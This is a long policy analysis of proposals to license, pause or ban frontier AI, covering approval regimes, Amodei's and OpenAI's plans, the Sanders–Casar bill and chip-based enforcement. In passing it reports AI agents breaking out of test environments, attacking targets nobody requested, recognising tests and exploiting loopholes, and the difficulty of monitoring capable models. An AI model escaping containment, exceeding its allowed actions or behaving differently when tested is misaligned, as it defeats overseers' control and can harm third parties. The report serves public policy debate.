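Free-market critics object to the comparison with medicine for other reasons. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* calls the FDA model "suboptimal, because AI models are not drugs". Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos are a legitimate concern but thinks approval is the wrong response. They have a point, because a trial compares a drug's benefits and harms for one disease, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the harm often depends on how a particular customer sets it up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual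 Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly argues that even well-run model evaluations are not enough to prevent harm in use. But this is mainly a reason to exclude ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, from the approval process. A regime limited to a few catastrophic risks would not have to weigh every use.

Even that regime needs an agreed level of acceptable risk. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* imagines a government with no experience of regulating drugs. A new medicine helps millions of people but puts a handful in hospital. The company considers this a normal rate of side effects, the officials are appalled that it would release such a chemical, and the two sides stop trusting each other. Drug regulators settled such questions over decades, but nobody has yet settled whether 300 attempted break-outs in a million runs is a reason to withdraw a model.

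### When to require permission

Approval before release has the best evidence behind it, because the regulator can examine the finished model with its safeguards. It also comes last.

| Permission needed before | What the regulator can examine | What the decision comes too late to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned compute, security, test environments, results from earlier models | Theft or misuse of earlier models |
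| Internal use | The trained model | Break-ins during training and testing; theft of the weights during training |
| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | All of the above; harm from internal use, including work on a successor |

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during research and testing. Release approval would have come too late to prevent any of them. Approval before internal use would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was still testing its models at the time. An approval regime could also make such accidents more common, because it would require more testing of dangerous abilities.

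The rules would therefore have to cover the tests themselves. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research. There is a precedent in medicine, where an American company generally files its plan with the FDA before first giving a new drug to people, then waits 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. At this stage nobody knows whether the drug works, and the agency mostly judges whether the company is taking sensible precautions.

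A permit to train could work the same way. The regulator would check that the test environment has no route to the internet, that the weights are well protected, and that the company has decided what result would make it stop. This is the most practical form of approval before training because the regulator would not have to predict what the model will be able to do.

Delay at this stage can be expensive. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each and stand idle during a 30-day review, the delay costs about $144 million. Companies can avoid most of that cost by applying early or giving the chips other work. A refusal after training costs more, because the developer has already paid for the run, and the regulator will feel pressure not to waste that money.

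### China's tests for chatbots

China has run a form of release approval since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices review the filing, and the company waits for the review to finish before it opens the service to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

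A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 describes the tests. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is incitement to overthrow the socialist system. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, which stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

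So a government can run an approval regime for hundreds of AI services without halting the industry. But the Chinese authorities mostly test what a model tells users, and they have already decided which answers are wrong. A regulator trying to prevent loss of control would lack such known failures and agreed tests. The Interim Measures also exempt research and services not open to the public in China, so a company there can train a frontier model and use it internally without this approval.

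### The Fable 5 suspension

The United States has blocked a frontier model without having an approval regime. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, writes Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, in Persuasion. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to the Cato Institute, it found the order too complex to enforce any other way. An online service would have to establish the nationality of every user, including foreign employees of American customers.

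In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write that the Commerce Department cited national security risks and that the White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

This withdrawal came without any of the earlier steps, as Anthropic had no application to make and no published standard to meet. The Cato Institute objects that the industry had no warning that the government could use export controls in this way, and still does not know what the government would consider a "safe" or "dangerous" model. This uncertainty also hurts businesses abroad that depend on the models. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent,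 accountable and stable than a statute.

Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, but its complaints about the suspension support having some written procedure. The episode shows that an American government will block a model if it is worried enough, even if Congress has not passed a licensing law. A statute could at least require reasons, evidence, a time limit and an appeal. But it would also make blocking models routine, as opponents of licensing fear.

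### How Amodei's position changed

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly campaigned for disclosure laws. Amodei wrote in the June essay that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He thought the hacking abilities of Mythos had resolved this uncertainty. He argued that the government should now be able to block or reverse a release, but only over the four risks he named, and with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and call for harsher measures, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

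Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. Ball (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems were getting better at building their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

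The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release, and they report serious incidents.
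2. A government agency or a licensed outsider tests and audits the models. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and can stop the training or deployment of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety.

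The power to block now covers training, which is a large change in five months. A developer might still be free to continue until the regulator acts, whereas a strict approval regime would make it wait for permission. This difference would matter most if the agency were short of staff, as a new agency probably would be. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, but leaves the agency to set them.

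Thezvi supports the testing requirement but doubts that it would make companies change anything, since the major developers already test their models and use outside testers. He also expects companies to game the risk reports. He notes that Anthropic itself has one framework written to comply with SB 53 and a separate safety policy of its own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to make such gaming harder. Anthropic's risk reports are hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded in September, in a line that Ball quotes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who worked inside the company and had access to its systems could read the results it left out. Amodei bases the idea on bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks for years at a time.

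Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit evaluators. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Thezvi reports that the companies are doing useful things but have not given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. That concern is reasonable, and a statute could ease it with secrecy duties and penalties for leaks, as banking law does.

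Access alone doesn't change what a company does. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it and had not forced it to fix them. An AI evaluator who finds a serious danger needs to be able to report it to someone with the power to stop the work. The third of Amodei's principles therefore depends heavily on the second.

### The waiting period

During the wait, people would study the new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and he thinks models may be capable of this in the near future. He does not object to AI helping human researchers, which already happens.

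A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone and the new one makes it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days. In general:

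delay = wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would set research back 48 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when a model is a big advance on the last one, which is when people most need time to study it. A company that releases many small improvements would lose little time at each step.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait after each frontier model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two". The 60-day wait added less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day wait, so if that pattern continues, a 90-day wait would add about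 190 days at most. The exact figures deserve little trust because they come from a model of something nobody has yet observed. But the reason for the small effect, that the previous AI model is nearly as good as the new one, is convincing.

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI reached a similar view. According to Common Dreams, he said that the proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in them would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The best reply is that the wait is only one of the five principles, and that the agency could extend it, or could block a model outright under the second or fifth. This works only if the agency is willing to use those powers against companies the government also sees as a national asset. If the aim is to gain a year or more, the law should state a longer wait and let the agency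 shorten it.

The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches notes that under Anthropic's 14-day trial, the company decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. The line is often unclear. For example, a better method for getting a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful for research. Embedded evaluators could check how the company uses the exemption, which outsiders cannot do now. Legislators would also need to define when training ends, because a company that trains a model continuously could dispute when the wait begins.

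### OpenAI's staged limits

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they think people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it far exceeded what people can understand. The limits would rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as people's abilities develop.

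A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each limit. OpenAI would measure these limits partly by perplexity. It suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, and finds that this monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei's plan in treating a very large gap between AI and people as a danger even if the AI is aligned. Amodei's fifth principle lets capabilities keep growing as long as safety keeps up. Altman and Brockman also believe society should decide how large the gap may become. But they don't say what any limit should be, and InfoCom reports that they leave open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do. Amodei does specify the length of the wait and an agency that could stop a company.

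OpenAI's reason for wanting common standards is sound. It says that pausing its own training put it at a competitive disadvantage, which shared rules would remove. Without an enforcer, however, shared rules would remove it only if every competitor complied, and OpenAI says it did not know whether other companies were applying standards comparable to its own.

### Who gains from a licence

An established company can keep selling its old models while it waits for permission, but a newcomer with a single model has nothing to sell. This is the strongest form of the argument that licensing protects incumbents, and it holds even if the regulator is fair. Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, which helps until one of them approaches the frontier and becomes a serious competitor. A legislature could reduce the problem with fixed deadlines, publicly funded testing and the same published standard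 for everyone, but newcomers would still have no sales while they waited.

Freedom Bunker relays a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, the entrepreneur who accuses incumbents of writing the rules for themselves, that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the regulators who would have a kill switch over it. Amodei's June essay did ask for protections against favouritism, but it did not specify them. After the Fable 5 suspension, a bill would need to do so, for instance by requiring published reasons and fast court review, and by making it hard for the President to dismiss the officials.

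The charge of self-interest also fits badly with Anthropic's lobbying. According to Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was an industry draft of October 2026 that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. If Anthropic's aim were to shut out competitors, it would want licensing, which is much stricter. Bullock concludes that Anthropic wants to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little oversight as possible.

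Bullock predicts that Anthropic will in practice oppose laws based on the five principles. Amodei has partly answered this in advance by promising to make such laws one of his top priorities as chief executive. To test the prediction, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. Congress already has a partial version, the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal agency limit the growth of capabilities.

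## Banning or pausing: what would be forbidden, and the arguments

Supporters of a ban or a pause want legislators, not an agency, to decide how far AI capabilities may grow, and to forbid some development outright. Their proposals take four forms: a pause with an end date, a cap on training compute, a halt that lasts until a condition is met, and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### From a six-month letter to a federal bill

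The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000 people, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

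No company stopped and no government stepped in. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, wanted an indefinite halt instead. His objection applies to any pause with an end date, because the pause would expire whether or not anyone had made the technology safer.

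A compute cap has no end date. In *Taking control*, a paper aimed at the British AI safety summit of November 2023, Miotti (2025) proposed that governments forbid training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except in one secure international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Developers training below that cap but above a second threshold, for which Miotti gives no figure, would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Miotti admits that experts do not know how to show this, so in practice this training might be forbidden too. The consortium could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had convincing evidence of safety, so the plan is closer to a public monopoly than to a ban.

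The cap was strict even in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit of 10^24. Computing 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, at $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Miotti expected the consortium to adjust the cap as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, the consortium would have had to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP by late 2026 to keep the same capabilities out of reach. That much computing costs about $50,000, so a rule meant for a few giant companies would now cover many university departments.

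In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. This is a conditional pause, although newspapers called it a ban. Its weak point is that nobody has said who would decide that scientists broadly agreed, or how many could dissent.

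Sanders's first attempt at legislation, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers sites used to develop or run AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 20 megawatts would power about 14,000 chips, which could do 10^25 operations in about three weeks. The bill does not forbid any training run, so a company that already owns a large data centre could keep training models there.

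| Proposal | Design | What stays legal | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause with a date | Selling existing models; training up to GPT-4's level | At least six months pass |
| *Taking control* | Compute cap | Training below the lower threshold; between the two, training with a regulator's consent | The consortium raises the cap |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Halt until a condition holds | All AI short of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
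| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Halt until a condition holds | Training and selling models with existing data centres | Laws on AI approval, jobs, shared wealth, energy bills, climate and local consent, one of which ends the moratorium |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Permanent ban, plus a halt on advanced AI | Developing models below 10^25 operations that lack the forbidden capabilities | For the halt, a new department with staff and rules; for the ban, only repeal |

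### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced this bill on 3 September 2026 without releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September, and the text is now public. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that outperform people at most kinds of cognitive work, and the other covers systems that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

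The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Such a company would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

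According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly break the law, and companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. Companies would also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

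The pause ends when the department has its staff and its rules, even if superintelligence is no safer by then. A President who wanted superintelligence could hire quickly and write weak rules. A hostile Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department. As a rough guide to the normal pace, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its main mortgage rules two and a half years after Congress created it in July 2010.

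Progress would continue during that time, because companies could still train models using just under 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency kept tripling each year, after two and a half years those models would match ones that took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train when the pause began. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a smaller amount, by early 2026. This estimate is pessimistic, because efficiency would likely improve more slowly if researchers could not test their ideas on larger models. But the department would still need the power to lower the threshold, because otherwise the pause could stop being effective before it legally ended.

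### Would GPT-6 Astra already be illegal?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The summary that Sanders and Casar published that day defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Astra may meet that definition.

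Astra has nearly mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which very few people could attempt, and frontier models write and translate better than most people. But Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, and success at two-day software tasks is weak evidence of whether a model could run a project for a year.

The answer depends mostly on which humans the law has in mind, and the summary does not say. Suppose a court divides cognitive work into ten domains and finds the following results for a model, which are invented for illustration:

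| Compared with | Domains where the model does better | "A broad range of domains" | "Most domains" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| A typical professional in each field | 5 of 10 | Arguably | No, by one domain |
| The best expert in each field | 2 of 10 | Probably not | No |

The sponsors narrowed the wording before they introduced the bill. Their September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The new wording is better, but it changes the result only in the middle row. Compared with an average adult, Astra probably meets the September 3 definition and may well meet the later one, but it meets neither when compared with the best experts.

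If Astra does count, the ban would apply to a product that people already use. The bill forbids acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as building it, so a hospital that bought access might also be breaking the law. The sponsors evidently do not want this, since Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI. Prosecutors would also struggle, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a developer facing 20 years in prison would have a good argument that this law is too unclear.

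If Astra does not count, the ban forbids nothing yet, and companies can keep building more capable models without knowing where the limit is. A developer would discover that a model violated the ban only after training it. Each new model would be slightly better than the last, and its developer would argue that it was still legal. The ban would clearly apply only once a system clearly outperformed the best experts in most fields, and by then the system the sponsors fear would already exist.

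The definition based on disempowering humanity is closer to the actual danger and would not cover a system that was merely good at everything. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so regulators could test only for parts of that ability, such as hacking and deception.

The bill lists such warning signs under the name "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described this part as a ban, while Stan says the bill's summary treats self-modification as a sign to watch for. The difference matters because any good language model can write a convincing lie. If the ability to deceive were enough to make a system illegal, the bill would ban most frontier models, whether or not they met its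 definition of superintelligence.

A better definition would name the comparison group, list the tasks, and require that the system can act on its own for long periods. The last requirement would exempt a system that answers hard questions but cannot pursue a goal for weeks. The Senate bill S. 2938 includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman performance in its definition, according to Congress Docket. Legislators would still need a compute or perplexity limit to stop a training run before it produced the forbidden system.

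### The argument for a ban

Miotti makes the case for an international prohibition in Persuasion. His argument rests on four premises:

1. People may be unable to control a superintelligent system.
2. Nobody can yet show that they could.
3. The loss would be permanent.
4. Weaker rules would not stop the work in time.

On control, Miotti points out that developers grow AI systems from data instead of programming them line by line, so they do not know how the systems work. He cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also cites the July 2026 break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents wrote messages such as "We should obey collective".

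The best objection is that those agents were pursuing a goal people had given them, in a poorly isolated test of their hacking ability. That is careless engineering, and it does not show that a more intelligent system would want power. But the premise is only that people may lose control. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to the data centre bill. Such numbers are guesses, since there are no earlier superintelligences to check them against. Still, opponents lack the good evidence they would need to put the chance near zero.

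Opponents of a ban can object more strongly to the demand for proof. Nobody can prove that a machine they have never built is safe, and researchers had to study capable models that companies had already built to learn that models recognise tests and exploit loopholes. A ban might therefore block the research that could justify lifting it. Miotti's supporters can reply that if researchers understand 3% of existing models, they have years of work to do without a better one. That seems right for now. But because the premise includes the word "yet", it supports a halt until someone can demonstrate control, rather than a permanent ban that no evidence could lift.

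One objection to the claim about permanence is that delaying AI's benefits also causes permanent losses, such as the death of a patient whose disease a better AI system would have helped to cure. In *Taking control*, Miotti replies that most applied research, such as cancer detection, does not depend on ever-larger general systems. This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because general-purpose models have since become useful in mathematics and research, and the bill would pause the development of the most capable ones. Still, a society can reverse a pause but not its own extinction. This difference supports a pause much more than a ban, because each further year of prohibition adds to the losses, and a ban has no planned date for weighing them again.

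The sponsors support their claim about weaker rules with the companies' record. Sanders's office lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, and says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back them up. That gives too little credit to the voluntary pauses of August 2026, but no outsider could have made the companies pause, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge by then.

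Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The obvious candidate for such an approach is an approval regime that can block training. In principle, it could stop the same system at the same point as a ban and let everything else continue. Supporters of a ban answer that officials would have to refuse a company that had already spent billions, based on tests that the model may recognize as tests. A ban spares officials that decision, but they would still need much the same tests to establish that a system falls under it. The claim that nothing short of a ban would be enough is therefore easy to defend against disclosure laws and voluntary promises, but it holds against a strong approval regime only if officials would rarely refuse.

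### The end of a pause, and the countries that ignore it

A pause might lead to a burst of progress when it ends. Suppose a pause lasted two and a half years, and companies kept buying enough chips to increase the compute available for training fivefold each year. The first training run afterwards could use 56 times as much compute as the last one before the pause. People would then have to adjust to the changes all at once instead of in several smaller steps, and safety researchers would have no experience with the intermediate models that would otherwise have been built.

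The jump would probably be smaller than that. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, though they would still need many to serve customers. A regulator could also raise the limit in stages. Sanders's two bills would work better together, because the ban pauses the largest training runs but allows data centre construction, which the other bill stops without limiting training. With both in force, few new chips would accumulate in the United States during the pause. But the data centre moratorium would last until Congress had legislated on union jobs and electricity bills, which have little to do with whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

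Countries that ignore a pause could gain on those that observe it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Amodei said much the same in February about slowing down.

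Miotti replies that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a system that could overpower its own security forces. This is true if the system is uncontrollable, but a government that believes it could stay in control would see an advantage in building one. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The international case for a ban therefore depends on persuading rival governments that they could not control such a system. The evidence for this is enough to justify caution, but it may not be enough to make a government give up a military lead. The Act directs the US government to seek international agreements and to use export controls, but its pause would start regardless of progress on either.

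### Earlier bans on research

Scientists have paused promising research before. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded, and later relaxed them because the feared accidents did not happen.

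This is the most encouraging precedent for halting work until a condition is met, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The field was small, public money paid for most of it, and nobody had products to lose. Biologists also knew how to limit the risk, by working in sealed laboratories with weakened bacteria. Frontier AI companies have investors, customers and competitors, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that they seal their test environments poorly.

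Bans on human cloning have lasted much longer. After the birth of Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, dozens of countries made it illegal to create a cloned baby, and Britain set a maximum prison sentence of ten years. Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human, even though Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys with a technique similar to the one used for Dolly. The United States has no federal ban, so law alone does not explain this restraint. Few people want a clone, most attempts fail, and no country would become more powerful by making one. Superintelligence is different because many people want it and expect to profit from it.

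Biological weapons are a closer match, since governments saw a military advantage in them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but allows research for peaceful and protective purposes. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax that leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention had no inspectors, a mistake an AI treaty need not repeat, but most of its members seem to have obeyed it. Compliance was easier because such weapons are hard to aim and the United States had already given up its own in 1969.

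Miotti prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons. No country has used them in war since 1945, but nine countries have built them. If superintelligence becomes dangerous as soon as it exists, it isn't very reassuring that governments built nuclear weapons and then refrained from using them. Overall, the record suggests that a ban can last for decades when few people badly want what it forbids. When governments do want it, a ban needs inspection and may still fail.

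### Polls and votes

Poll respondents tend to favour slowing AI down, but the results depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that supports regulation, found that 82% of Americans preferred "slowing down the development of AI" and 8% preferred speeding it up. In a British YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, 74% thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Miotti cites both polls in support of his proposals, although neither result is about a 10^24 FLOP cap. People who want to slow AI down may not want to ban it, and the quoted phrases omit possible drawbacks, such as delayed cures or China taking the lead.

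A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 addressed the question more directly. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either until it was proved safe and controllable or permanently. That figure combines supporters of a conditional halt with supporters of a permanent ban, so it fits the Statement on Superintelligence better than it fits the Sanders–Casar bill. Campaigners paid for all three polls, and the two from 2023 predate most of what people now know about AI.

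Some people inside the companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes his warning that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

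The American bill was still in committee in November and will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities may give it a hearing, but many Democrats prefer milder rules. Trump would almost certainly veto it. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A federal ban before he leaves office in January 2029 would therefore need two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress.

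## Enforcing a ban or pause through chips and inspection

If governments want the AI that a ban forbids, the ban needs inspectors to check compliance. Inspectors would count the chips used to train a model, because the model itself is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, according to an interview in Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. That many chips cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a small city, which makes them hard to hide.

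In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping known chips from doing forbidden work, making sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding chips that someone has hidden. They think governments could do the first two with existing methods if they were willing to shut down chips and factories as a last resort. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical as the limit on training gets lower.

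### Who makes the chips

| Point in the supply chain | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Advanced AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) makes about 90% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | Mostly TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
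| Data centres | Many owners in many countries |

The figure for TSMC comes from the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). With so few suppliers, a handful of governments could stop or monitor the production of new AI chips. A secret factory is unrealistic for now because one ASML machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and even China, which has come closest to building a complete domestic supply chain, still needs foreign parts. New capacity takes years to build, even for companies with plenty of money, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

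Some factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones, so closing them would do a lot of unnecessary damage. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI chips are different enough for inspectors to let the other production lines continue. That seems right for existing designs. But stopping production would not affect the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that companies have already bought.

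### From a register to a response

Inspectors would need a register of those chips. Each country would declare what it had when it joined an agreement, and monitors would follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that existing chips leave long paper trails, because a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment wants to deduct it from its taxes. Such records are a good way to find a company's chips, but not chips that a government keeps out of its records.

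Enforcers must then check where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Of the rest, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch could match only 15% of all the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites and had no legal powers. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings.

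A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server would send it a signal and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Owners would have to be prevented from switching this function off, because the test can't locate a chip that doesn't reply.

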